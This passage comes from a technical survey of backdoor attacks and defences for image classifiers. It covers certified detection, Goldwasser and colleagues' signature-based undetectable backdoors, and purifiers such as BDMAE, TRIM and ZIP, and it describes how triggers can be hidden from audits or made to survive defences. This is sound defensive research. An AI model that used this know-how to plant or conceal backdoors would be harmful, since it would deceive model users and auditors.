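To decide what counts as high, the auditor trains a set of clean "shadow" models on their own data and computes the same score for each. With 100 shadow models and the usual 5% significance level, CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than at least 95 of them. The auditor may also discard the highest shadow scores as outliers. Discarding the top 20 lowers the threshold to 76.

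CBD needs only the suspect model's predicted labels, and 10,240 noisy images are enough for a ten-class model. Training the shadow models is its most demanding step. The tests used up to 100 of them, trained on 5,000 clean images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet), although ten worked nearly as well on most attacks. The shadow models also had the same architecture as the suspect model, which a customer usually does not know.

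The certificate is a condition on the attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the test images, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Let $\pi$ be the lowest probability, over the same images, that a triggered image keeps the target label under noise. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $s^*$ the alarm threshold from the shadow models, CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

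$$\Delta < \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(1-s^*) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$, $s^* = 0.4$ and $\pi = 0.95$, the guarantee covers triggers of size up to 1.90. If noise breaks the trigger more often and $\pi$ is 0.6, it covers only sizes up to 0.51.

The auditor knows neither $\Delta$ nor $\pi$ for a suspect model. If CBD raises no alarm, that rules out a backdoor meeting the condition, but the model could still contain a larger or more fragile trigger. The guarantee also assumes a single trigger and a single target class. It applies to exact probabilities, but CBD only estimates these from 1,024 noisy copies.

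Xiang and colleagues first tested faint random triggers of size at most 0.75. The certificate covered 98% of these attacks on German traffic signs, 84% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. With more familiar triggers, CBD still detected most attacks but could guarantee detection of far fewer. The table shows results with the top 20 shadow scores ignored. It gives the share of attacks CBD detected, with the share covered by the certificate in brackets.

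| Dataset | BadNets patch | Chessboard overlay | Blended | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) | 0% |
| SVHN | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) | 25% |

BadNets has low certified rates because its patch changes pixels so strongly that $\Delta$ is large. The false alarms on CIFAR-10 are consistent with an upper bound on the false-alarm rate that Xiang and colleagues prove, assuming that shadow models tend to score higher than well-trained clean models. The bound averages about 6% when no shadow scores are ignored and about 25% when the top 20 of 100 are ignored, so the setting that detects the most backdoors also permits many more false alarms.

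CBD does not detect WaNet, and its certificate does not cover the attack, because noise stops the trigger from working. When Xiang and colleagues classified many noisy copies of each image and took a majority vote, WaNet's attack success rate fell quickly, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

Better audits might cover more kinds of trigger, but no audit that relies on queries can cover them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* using digital signatures, which let software check who issued a message. The signer computes a signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

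Take a classifier $h$ with two possible outputs, 1 and −1, and split its input into three parts: most of the data $w$, a single bit $b$, and a block of bits $z$ long enough to hold a signature. The attacker builds

$$\tilde h(w,b,z) = \begin{cases} (-1)^b & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b),\\ h(w,b,z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets $b$ to the output they want, signs $(w,b)$ with the secret key and writes the signature into $z$. In a photograph, the attacker could store the signature in the last bits of the colour values. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, and common signatures are 512 bits long, so the attacker would change at most 513 values, including one for $b$, by one brightness level out of 255.

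The two classifiers give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input through queries would have forged a signature. The theorem therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist, in the strong sense that nobody can forge even a second signature for a message already signed. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of modern cryptography relies on. The auditor may use any strategy whose running time grows only polynomially with the security parameter, which here sets the length of the signature.

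The practical audits would miss this backdoor. Each image needs its own signature, so B3D has no common patch to find. A nearly valid signature has no effect, so AEVA's small perturbations don't help locate the trigger. CBD's certificate doesn't cover the attack because noise almost always invalidates a signature.

The proof applies only to a defender limited to queries. Someone who can read the network may notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to the weights, but only for two kinds of simple network with random features. These constructions rest on more specific assumptions, such as that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide a backdoor in more general networks by combining signatures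 with obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its workings are hard to read.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The 2022 paper also offers a defence that makes no attempt at detection. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs:

$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\,[h(x+t)], \qquad t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $h$ is the suspect model and $\tilde h$ its smoothed version. The theorem covers models that return a number between −1 and 1. For any such model, however malicious, it guarantees that

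$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert ,$$

so a trigger that is small compared with the noise cannot change the averaged output much. A second guarantee concerns accuracy. Smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of input values and $L$ limits how fast the true answer can change as the input changes. This part assumes that such a limit exists and that inputs are spread evenly over some region of space.

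Photographs are not spread evenly, and the theorem's guarantee would be weak even if they were. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images are at most $\sqrt d$ apart. If the true answer is −1 for some images and 1 for others, $L$ must then be at least $2/\sqrt d$, which makes the bound on the added error at least $4\sigma$. To keep that bound below 0.2, $\sigma$ must be below 0.05. At a noise level of 0.05, the theorem limits the output's movement to half its range only for triggers smaller than 0.013. Changing one colour value by four brightness levels out of 255 already exceeds this size.

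Smoothing may still work much better than the bound suggests. The limit on how far a trigger can move the output holds without assumptions about the data, so a defender can choose a larger $\sigma$ and measure the loss of accuracy on clean images. But smoothing needs many predictions for each image. By the standard bound the paper uses, estimating their average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740 queries, and to within 0.01 about 74,000.

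An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can also design a backdoor around it. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a larger trigger falls outside the guarantee and that error-correcting codes could help a signature survive some noise.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another weakness of smoothing. An attacker may corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, for example to put one person on a secret blacklist. Averaging over that neighbourhood then returns the corrupted answer. Their defences query the model on randomly drawn normal inputs, where an accurate model must usually be right.

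The simplest case is a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the true function is $2x + 1$ and the attacker has made the model return 100 at $x = 0$. The defender queries the model at 0.6 and 0.9, gets 2.2 and 2.8, and extends the line back to 0 to recover the correct answer of 1 without using the model's answer there. In higher dimensions, the method draws two random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, repeats this several times, and takes the median of the results, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

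The theorem for this method requires inputs spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. With $n$ input values, both the true labels and the model's answers must lie within $\delta/20n$ of the right kind of function on all but a small share of inputs:

- The true labels must be that close to a linear function (plus a constant).
- The model's answers must be that close to the true labels.

The defence then returns an answer within $\delta$ of a fixed clean function, for every input and with overwhelming probability. The number of queries does not grow with $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data. However, the model must be extremely accurate. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and $\delta = 0.1$, its usual error would have to be below about 0.0000016. A related theorem covers polynomials, but its accuracy requirement becomes even stricter as the degree rises.

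Another theorem covers inputs that are bits, again uniformly distributed. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, which depend on whether an odd or even number of chosen bits is set. The theorem assumes that the true labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights are all at least $\tau$ in size, and that the model's average squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2$. An error this small means that every important parity can be detected in the model. The defender finds these parities through queries, then re-estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. The result is almost the same whichever accurate model the defender started with, so the attacker has almost no control over it.

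These theorems apply only if the defender knows something about the correct labels in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, queries to the suspect model help little more than random labelled examples. Removing a backdoor is then about as hard as training a new model.

### What the theorems imply for image cleaners

A purifier may still be able to neutralise a backdoor that an auditor cannot detect. The auditor has to tell a backdoored model from a clean one, while the purifier only has to make the model answer correctly on the image at hand, which it can do without anyone knowing whether a backdoor exists.

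A customer can sometimes disable a signature backdoor even though queries cannot reveal that the model contains one. If the signature sits in the last bits of the colour values, the customer can set those bits to zero before sending any image. This removes the signature without visibly changing the picture, and the model answers as the original classifier would. An attacker who expected this could hide the signature in more robust features of the image, so zeroing the bits defeats this version of the attack but may not defeat others.

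For this reason, the undetectability theorem does not refute practical image cleaners. It also concerns a backdoor that someone builds into the network, whereas in BadNets, Blended and WaNet the model learns its trigger during training. The audits above often find such learned triggers.

The removal theorems also do not show that practical cleaners work. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs are close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a short sum of parities. Practical cleaners may also paint over a patch or rebuild an image with a generator, and the theorems cover neither operation. The smoothing theorem is the closest to practice, since many cleaners add noise, but it concerns an average over many noisy copies and offers little protection against a high-contrast patch.

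To prove that a purifier works, one would have to show that the model is accurate on purified clean images, and that it responds to purified triggered images as it does to purified clean images with the same true labels. A customer can check the first condition with a set of labelled clean images. The second depends on the trigger, which the customer does not know, so researchers have to test purifiers against one attack at a time.

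## Finding a local trigger and painting over it

A patch trigger occupies one small part of an image, so a defender who can query the classifier can look for it by hiding one part at a time. For example, the backdoored classifier labels the ship image "horse" because of a patch in the corner. Covering the bow or the horizon doesn't change the label, but covering the corner changes it to "ship". The defender can then fill the corner with plausible water, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and use the corrected label.

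Februus, a white-box defence from 2020, finds the patch with a heatmap computed inside the model and repaints it with an image generator. A black-box defender has to find the patch by querying the model. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the obvious method, sliding a cover across the picture, fails. An image of ordinary size has too many possible positions and shapes to try, and an irregular trigger may still work when part of it remains visible.

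### BDMAE: scoring a grid of squares

Sun and colleagues' method, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. The autoencoder divides an image into a 14×14 grid and can rebuild a recognisable picture with 147 of the 196 squares hidden, so the defender can hide three quarters of the image at once and still get a sensible label from the classifier. BDMAE needs only the classifier's labels and a public autoencoder, with no images from the task.

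It starts with 25 random masks, each hiding 75% of the squares. The autoencoder fills the gaps, the classifier labels each result, and BDMAE gives every square two scores. The image score measures how much the rebuilt square differs in structure from the original. It tends to be high on a trigger, because the autoencoder has no reason to reproduce a foreign patch from its surroundings. The label score is the share of masks that both hid the square and changed the label:

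$$S(s) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} m_k(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tilde x_k) \neq f(x)\},$$

where $m_k(s)$ equals 1 if mask $k$ hides square $s$, and $\tilde x_k$ is the image rebuilt under that mask.

Suppose the trigger fits inside one square and the label changes exactly when a mask hides it. About 19 of the 25 masks will hide it, so that square scores 0.76. But each of those masks also hides three quarters of the other squares, so a square without the trigger still scores about 0.57. With so few masks, chance can easily obscure the difference. Larger triggers are harder to hide completely. A 3×3 patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image overlaps four squares, and a random mask hides all four only about 31% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that the label score suits small triggers and the image score suits large ones, so BDMAE averages the two.

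Before averaging, the method refines each score in ten rounds. In each round, it hides half of the most suspicious squares and checks whether the label changes. The choice of squares is partly random, but it favours high scores and squares next to those already chosen, because most triggers are connected shapes. If the label changes, the scores of the hidden half rise by 0.05 and those of the other half fall by 0.05. Otherwise, the adjustments are reversed.

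BDMAE then repaints the squares whose average score exceeds a threshold. It does this at five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4, and merges the results. If the lowest threshold would select more than 25% of the image, BDMAE raises all five. The procedure takes about 47 predictions per image: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 20 for refinement and one for the repaired image.

On CIFAR-10, with results averaged over several patch triggers, BDMAE reached a poisoned accuracy (PA) of 91.1% and lowered clean accuracy (CA) only from 93.3% to 92.7%. It did worse on larger photographs, with CA falling from 84.0% to 72.6% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The loss was almost identical for models without a backdoor, so it comes from the repainting.

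The image score causes part of the damage. Sun and colleagues explain that rebuilt large images can differ a good deal from the originals in background and detail, which makes clean squares look suspicious. Against a 2×2 coloured patch on the same dataset, the label score alone gave a CA of 76.5% and a PA of 79.1%, while the full method gave 72.7% and 78.3%.

### Sancdifi: noise where the classifier looks

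*Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sancdifi, which measures how much each pixel matters to the prediction. It hides random parts of the image with 2,000 different masks and observes how the class probabilities change. For each of the five most probable classes, it marks the most influential 5% of pixels. A diffusion model then adds heavy noise to the marked pixels and rebuilds them, guided by the unaltered pixels. A second pass adds weaker noise to the other pixels and rebuilds them.

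Confining the heavy noise to the marked pixels preserves more of the picture. On CIFAR-100, equally heavy noise over the whole image lowered CA by 47 percentage points, while Sancdifi lowered it by 10. The second pass deals with triggers outside the marked pixels. Against a faint pattern spread over the entire image, the attack success rate (ASR) was 20% with the second pass and 84% without it. Running that pass for 150 noise steps instead of 100 cut ASR to 3% but increased the loss of CA from 5 points to 15.

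May and colleagues report that Sancdifi has an ASR of 12% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100 against BadNets. Of the four defences they compared it with, three scored 11% on CIFAR-10, and all three with CIFAR-100 results scored 1%. These figures are close to the share of images that truly belong to the target class (10% and 1%), so May and colleagues probably counted those images as successful attacks. If so, Sancdifi's real ASR on CIFAR-10 is about 2%.

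### Triggers with no region to find

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 as baselines for SampDetox, their own two-stage defence.

| Attack | Trigger | BDMAE: PA | BDMAE: ASR | Sancdifi: PA | Sancdifi: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3×3 corner patch | 90.10% | 2.32% | 89.55% | 1.92% |
| Dynamic | separate trigger for each image | 75.78% | 12.57% | 68.89% | 7.92% |
| Blended | overlay | 14.88% | 96.46% | 51.12% | 15.06% |
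| SIG | overlay | 10.08% | 96.65% | 43.73% | 29.58% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 23.19% | 50.63% | 42.97% | 14.35% |
| BPP | fewer colour levels | 21.73% | 53.46% | 50.42% | 15.25% |

BDMAE is close to useless against Blended and SIG, because its PA of about 10% in these tests means almost no recovery. When it hides some squares, the overlay stays visible in all the others, and the autoencoder uses those to rebuild the hidden ones. Even perfect scores would not help much, because BDMAE repaints at most a quarter of the image.

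Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they designed BDMAE for local triggers and suggest transforming the whole image first when a trigger covers all of it. Their paper includes an attack called Blended, but its trigger is a 15×15 patch of noise in the lower right corner.

Sancdifi handles overlays better because its second pass treats the whole image, but it also lowers clean accuracy more. Under Blended, CA fell from 93.85% to 77.92% with Sancdifi and to 87.84% with BDMAE. The two methods took similar time on Yang and colleagues' own hardware, at 0.45 and 0.47 seconds per image. The difference would be much larger for a customer who pays per prediction, since Sancdifi needs about 2,000 predictions for each image and BDMAE about 47.

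### TRIM: testing one object at a time

TRIM, the 2026 defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, follows the outlines of things in the picture instead of a fixed grid. It uses only the returned label, along with several public models of its own:

1. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and parts of objects, divides the image into regions. TRIM drops very small regions and those that lie mostly inside others, and merges regions that overlap heavily.
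2. TRIM excludes any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. A small pre-trained network turns each remaining region into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and TRIM compares it with regions from earlier images.
4. TRIM repaints each unfamiliar region in a separate copy of the image. For large photographs it uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For small ones it uses the Telea algorithm, which fills a hole with weighted averages of nearby pixels.
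5. The classifier labels every copy. TRIM flags a region if repainting it changed the label.
6. TRIM joins all flagged regions into one mask, repaints the original image once under that mask, and sends the result to the classifier for the final label.

If $M_i$ is the mask of region $i$ and $\tilde x_i$ is the image with only that region repainted, the joint mask is

$$M = \bigcup_{i\,:\,f(\tilde x_i)\neq f(x)} M_i .$$

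One of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's examples is a photograph of a cassette player with a yellow square in the corner, which a backdoored classifier labels "tench", a kind of fish. TRIM repainted the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and the base of a monitor in turn, but the label stayed "tench". When it repainted the yellow square, the label changed to "cassette player".

The comparison in step 3 saves work when the same things keep appearing. TRIM stores the embeddings of regions it has tested in two lists, one for harmless regions and one for triggers. It scales embeddings to length 1 and measures the similarity of $z_i$ and $z_j$ as

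$$\kappa(z_i,z_j) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical regions score 1. If a new region scores above 0.9 against a stored one, TRIM reuses the old verdict and skips the repainting and the query. With $\gamma = 1$, this means a squared distance below about 0.105.

After 100 images, TRIM still had to repaint 37.12% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 75.78% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. After 1,000 images, those shares fell to 10.23% and 27.66%. TRIM will avoid less repainting for a customer whose pictures have little in common, and none for someone with a single photograph.

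Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77%, while average CA fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and CA from 81.58% to 76.81%. TRIM was least effective against input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image. It lowered their ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.12% to 16.34%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such triggers rarely match a stored one and are harder to isolate as a region.

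In Yang and colleagues' tests, BDMAE left an ASR of 12.57% on the same type of attack, listed above as Dynamic. The two experiments used different networks, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared TRIM with ShrinkPad, ZIP and FLARE, but not with BDMAE, its closest predecessor, so it is unclear whether following outlines works better than scoring a grid.

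### Checking TRIM's figures

TRIM and BDMAE were probably tested on different Blended triggers, so their ASRs of 6.13% and 96.46% may not be comparable. In the caption of their main table, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers as 3×3 pixels, with no exception for Blended, and they describe no Blended pattern that covers the whole image. TRIM's method also suggests a small trigger, because it tests regions no larger than a quarter of the image, and repainting one of them would leave most of a full-image overlay in place.

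The trigger size given in the caption can't be right for every row, however. A 3×3 trigger in a 256×256 photograph covers nine pixels, and the smallest minimum region size in the sensitivity tests is 32, so TRIM should usually discard such a trigger before testing it. The ImageNet-10 triggers may have been larger. Either way, the result is weak evidence that TRIM can remove an overlay, and the tests did not include SIG, WaNet or BPP.

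The Dynamic attack hardly worked on ImageNet-10 even without a defence. Its ASR was 10.46%, about what random guessing would give with ten classes. Excluding it makes TRIM look slightly better, because the average ASR over the other four attacks falls from 95.45% to 4.85%.

The main results also omit PA, even though Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy define successful purification as recovering the true label. They report PA only in a plot covering four attacks at different poisoning rates. Even with a low ASR, some purified images may therefore still get wrong labels other than the attacker's target.

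The reported running time is hard to reconcile with the method. With the area limit at 20% or 30%, TRIM found 51 to 53 regions in an average ImageNet-10 image and spent 7.2 to 7.4 seconds on repainting. But a single Stable Diffusion repainting took 5.87 seconds on the same hardware, so 51 of them would take about five minutes. Even with the cache, about 14 regions per image would still need repainting after 1,000 images, which would take about 80 seconds. The reported time would make sense if TRIM tested the candidates with the Telea algorithm, at 0.02 seconds each, and used Stable Diffusion only for the final repair, but in the paper's description, Stable Diffusion repaints the candidates in large photographs.

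The problem does not arise on CIFAR-10, because TRIM always uses Telea there and finds only about four regions per image. A customer would pay for about six predictions per small image and more than 50 per large one, before any savings from the cache.

### When the hidden region is the object

Painting over the ship in a clean photograph also changes the label, so a defender can mistake the object for a trigger.

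TRIM's main protection against this mistake is its area limit. In a test with a 24×24 patch on ImageNet-10, CA was 79.11% without a defence and 78.5% with the limit at 15%. CA fell to 62.0% with the limit at 35% and to 38.2% at 50%, while ASR rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose the default of 25% by experiment as a compromise, and it relies on the object being large and the trigger small. A distant stop sign may cover far less than a quarter of a street scene, and the label of a speed-limit sign depends on a single digit.

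When the assumption fails, an error almost always follows. If TRIM flags one region of a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, it does so because repainting that region changed the label. On a small image, the final repair repeats that repainting with the same algorithm, so it produces the same wrong label.

The published figures fit this account. For four attacks, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a false-positive rate as well as CA:

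| Attack | Dataset | False-positive rate | CA lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers | CIFAR-10 | 5.16% | 5.60 |
| Distributed trigger | CIFAR-10 | 2.92% | 1.89 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 5.06% | 4.53 |
| VSSC | ImageNet-10 | 6.19% | 5.44 |

If TRIM mistakenly caches part of a real object as a trigger, it will also remove similar parts from other images. This may explain why CA fell as matching became looser in another test, from 73.1% at a similarity threshold of 0.95 to 62.0% at 0.90 and 24.9% at 0.80.

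BDMAE faces the same ambiguity. In the ImageNet test above, its accuracy with the label score alone was 79.1% on triggered images and 76.5% on clean ones. This is probably because the score mainly flags the trigger when there is one. In a clean image, the label can change only when the masks damage real content, so BDMAE repaints that content instead.

SentiNet, an older defence that Abbasi and colleagues describe, adds a useful check by pasting the suspicious region onto other images and seeing whether they change to the same wrong label. A reusable trigger patch should change the labels of many unrelated images, while a piece of a ship's hull usually should not. The check needs extra queries and some other images, and it would probably miss triggers made for a single image. It could also mistake a large, distinctive object for a trigger, since pasting a whole stop sign onto a photograph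 may produce the label "stop sign".

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, adapt the approach to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. Their defence, CLIPGuard, scores each region by how far repainting it moves the image's embedding and how much it weakens the match with the captions that originally fitted best. These scores can detect a partial effect that would leave the top label unchanged. But repainting the main object also moves the embedding and weakens the match, so a high score could still come from either a trigger or the main object.

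### Two triggers in one image

Testing regions one at a time can also miss a trigger altogether. Suppose an attacker has put two patches on the ship. Patch A makes the classifier answer "horse" and patch B makes it answer "truck", but A wins when both are present:

| Repainted region | Label |
|---|---|
| None | horse |
| A | truck |
| B | horse |
| A and B | ship |

TRIM flags A because repainting it changes the label, but it does not flag B because A keeps the label at "horse" when B is repainted. The final repair removes only A, and the classifier outputs "truck". If both patches targeted "horse" and each were strong enough to produce that label alone, repainting either one would leave the label unchanged, and TRIM would flag neither.

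This problem affects BDMAE less because it hides most of the image at once. If each patch fits in one square, about 56% of BDMAE's random masks hide both patches. TRIM could remove A and then search the repaired image again, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that checking several versions of each image would increase the running time.

In their test with two separate triggers on CIFAR-10, ASR nevertheless fell from 91.56% to 3.45%, though they caution that this does not guarantee success when triggers interact. The result is also hard to interpret because they describe the final step in two ways. In the main text, TRIM repaints all flagged regions together, but in an appendix it removes only the first trigger it detects. If they counted an attack as successful only when the model predicted the stronger trigger's target label, the 3.45% would leave out images given the weaker trigger's label.

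A single trigger split into several pieces is easier to remove, because losing one piece may be enough to stop it from working. TRIM reduced the attack success rate of such a distributed trigger from 88.21% to 2.03%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy expect the cache to help with a weaker trigger in later images, since TRIM will already recognise the stronger one and can focus on the other regions. This would work only if TRIM repainted the known trigger before testing the rest, but the procedure they describe tests every region on the original image. The cache could even make matters worse. Patch B did not change the label, so TRIM stores it as harmless. If B later appears alone, TRIM may reuse that verdict and leave it in place.

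## Destroying triggers with blur or noise and rebuilding the image

Some triggers, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp, cover the whole image, so the defender has no region to find and repaint. The defender can instead alter every pixel enough that the trigger no longer affects the classifier, but this also damages the image's true content. ShrinkPad leaves the damage unrepaired, while ZIP and SampDetox use a diffusion model to repair it. All three work without querying the protected model.

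### ShrinkPad: moving the trigger out of place

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measured how closely a trigger at test time has to match the one in the training images. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, using a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the ASR sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

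A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move the whole image. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels, then pads it back to its original size with a border of random width on each side. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) specifies bilinear interpolation for the shrinking, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of its old neighbours, and zeros for the padding. If ShrinkPad removes four pixels from the width and height, a 32×32 image becomes 28×28 and can sit in 25 positions inside the old frame. A 3-pixel-wide trigger from the bottom right corner returns to that corner in only one of these positions, and it is then about 2.6 pixels wide.

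With a residual network on CIFAR-10, this cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 1.5%, while clean accuracy (CA) fell from 94.1% to 91.4%. For the Blended and Label Consistent attacks, the ASR was 1.8% and 4.8%, and CA fell by 2.5 and 3.2 points. With VGG-19, CA fell by 3.2 to 4.3 points. Flipping the picture left to right lowered CA by less than one point and worked just as well on BadNets and Blended, but it left an ASR of 98.8% for Label Consistent, whose trigger is symmetric.

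ShrinkPad lowered CA much more in later tests. Yang and colleagues measured a fall from 92.00% to 71.63% under BadNets, with a poisoned accuracy (PA) of 66.06%, and the ZIP paper reports a fall from 82.31% to 62.89%. Training may explain part of the difference, because many people train image classifiers on randomly shifted and padded copies of each picture, which would make a network more tolerant of ShrinkPad. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which presents a defence that works on a network's internal representations, also found that ShrinkPad's PA varied widely between attacks and datasets. ShrinkPad is fast, though, taking roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds per image.

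An attacker can prepare for ShrinkPad. Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned images before training, so the network learned to respond to the trigger in many positions and sizes. The PhysicalBA attack also varies the trigger's place and appearance. In the ZIP paper's tests, ShrinkPad left PhysicalBA with an attack success rate of 90.50% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on German traffic signs.

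### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

To train a diffusion model, researchers take ordinary pictures and add random noise over many steps, usually 1,000. A schedule fixes the amount $\beta_t$ of new noise at each step $t$. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$. The noisy picture at step $t$ is then

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

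where $x_0$ is the original picture. As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the picture fades into noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate $z$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Subtracting its estimate gives a guess at the original:

$$x_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Under heavy noise a single guess is poor, so the model works backwards one step at a time:

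$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z ,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise, added at every step except the last, and the schedule also fixes its strength $\sigma_t$. A faster variant called DDIM skips most of the steps.

The network replaces the noise with whatever its training pictures make likely. If noise hides part of a ship's hull, the model paints in more hull. Defenders hope it won't paint the trigger back in, because its training pictures contained no triggers. But if there is too little noise, the trigger is still visible in $x_t$, and the network may preserve it like any other part of the picture. If there is too much, the network paints a different picture.

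### ZIP: blurring first and steering the repair

ZIP, from *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, starts the diffusion model from pure noise and steers it towards a blurred copy of the suspect image. The blur $A$ replaces each small block of pixels with its average, and $A^\dagger$ copies that average back to every pixel in the block. Any picture then splits exactly into a coarse part and the detail that blurring removes:

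$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I - A^\dagger A)\,x .$$

For example, a 2×2 block with brightness values of 200, 200, 200 and 40 has an average of 160. The coarse part is therefore 160 in all four places, and the detail is 40, 40, 40 and −120. ZIP discards the detail and uses the diffusion model to generate new detail that fits the coarse part.

At every step, ZIP takes the network's current guess at the finished picture, keeps its detail and replaces its coarse part with the blurred suspect image. If $p$ is the change that the trigger made to the clean picture $x$, the correct rule would be

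$$x_{0|t} \;\leftarrow\; A^\dagger A(x+p) \;-\; A^\dagger A p \;+\; (I-A^\dagger A)\,x_{0|t} .$$

The middle term subtracts the blurred trigger. The defender doesn't know $p$, so ZIP leaves this term out.

Shi and colleagues give three reasons why the omission should do little harm. The term has almost no weight in the early steps, triggers are usually faint compared with the picture, and most of them consist of fine detail that a blur removes. They also prove a bound on the error that the omission introduces at each step. But according to their own corollary, the finished image is

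$$\hat x_0 = x_0 + A^\dagger A p + \delta, \qquad A\delta = 0,$$

so the blurred trigger remains in it. The leftover error $\delta$ affects only the fine detail, and the corollary puts no limit on its size there.

How much of a trigger survives averaging over 2×2 blocks depends on its texture. A checkerboard that brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels equally disappears, because the changes within each block cancel out. A trigger that darkens one pixel of a block by 200 leaves all four pixels 50 darker. The sine wave of the SIG attack is harder to remove. Yang and colleagues set three waves across a CIFAR-10 image, so the pattern repeats about every 11 pixels, and averaging pairs of pixels leaves about 96% of its height. Shi and colleagues did not test ZIP against SIG, but Yang and colleagues did and measured an ASR of 36.58% with the defence in place.

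ZIP also relaxes the steering towards the end. Let $\hat x_t$ be the steered picture at step $t$ and $x_t$ the unsteered one. ZIP continues from a mixture of the two,

$$\tilde x_t = (1-\bar\alpha_t^{\lambda})\,\hat x_t + \bar\alpha_t^{\lambda}\,x_t .$$

Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is small and the blurred image determines the coarse part. Near the end, $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches 1 and the diffusion model can also alter the coarse part. With a smaller $\lambda$, this happens sooner. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, for example, the unsteered picture has a weight of 0.81 with $\lambda = 2$ and 0.35 with $\lambda = 10$.

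This relaxation probably matters more than the blur in removing overlays. DDNM, an earlier image-repair method that uses the same split, holds the coarse part fixed throughout, which seems to restore the overlay along with the picture. For the Blended attack on Imagenette (256×256 photographs in ten classes), the ASR was 93.37% after blurring followed by DDNM, 79.41% after blurring alone, and 8.35% after ZIP.

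### ZIP's results and how its settings were chosen

Shi and colleagues compared ZIP with ShrinkPad and with plain blurring:

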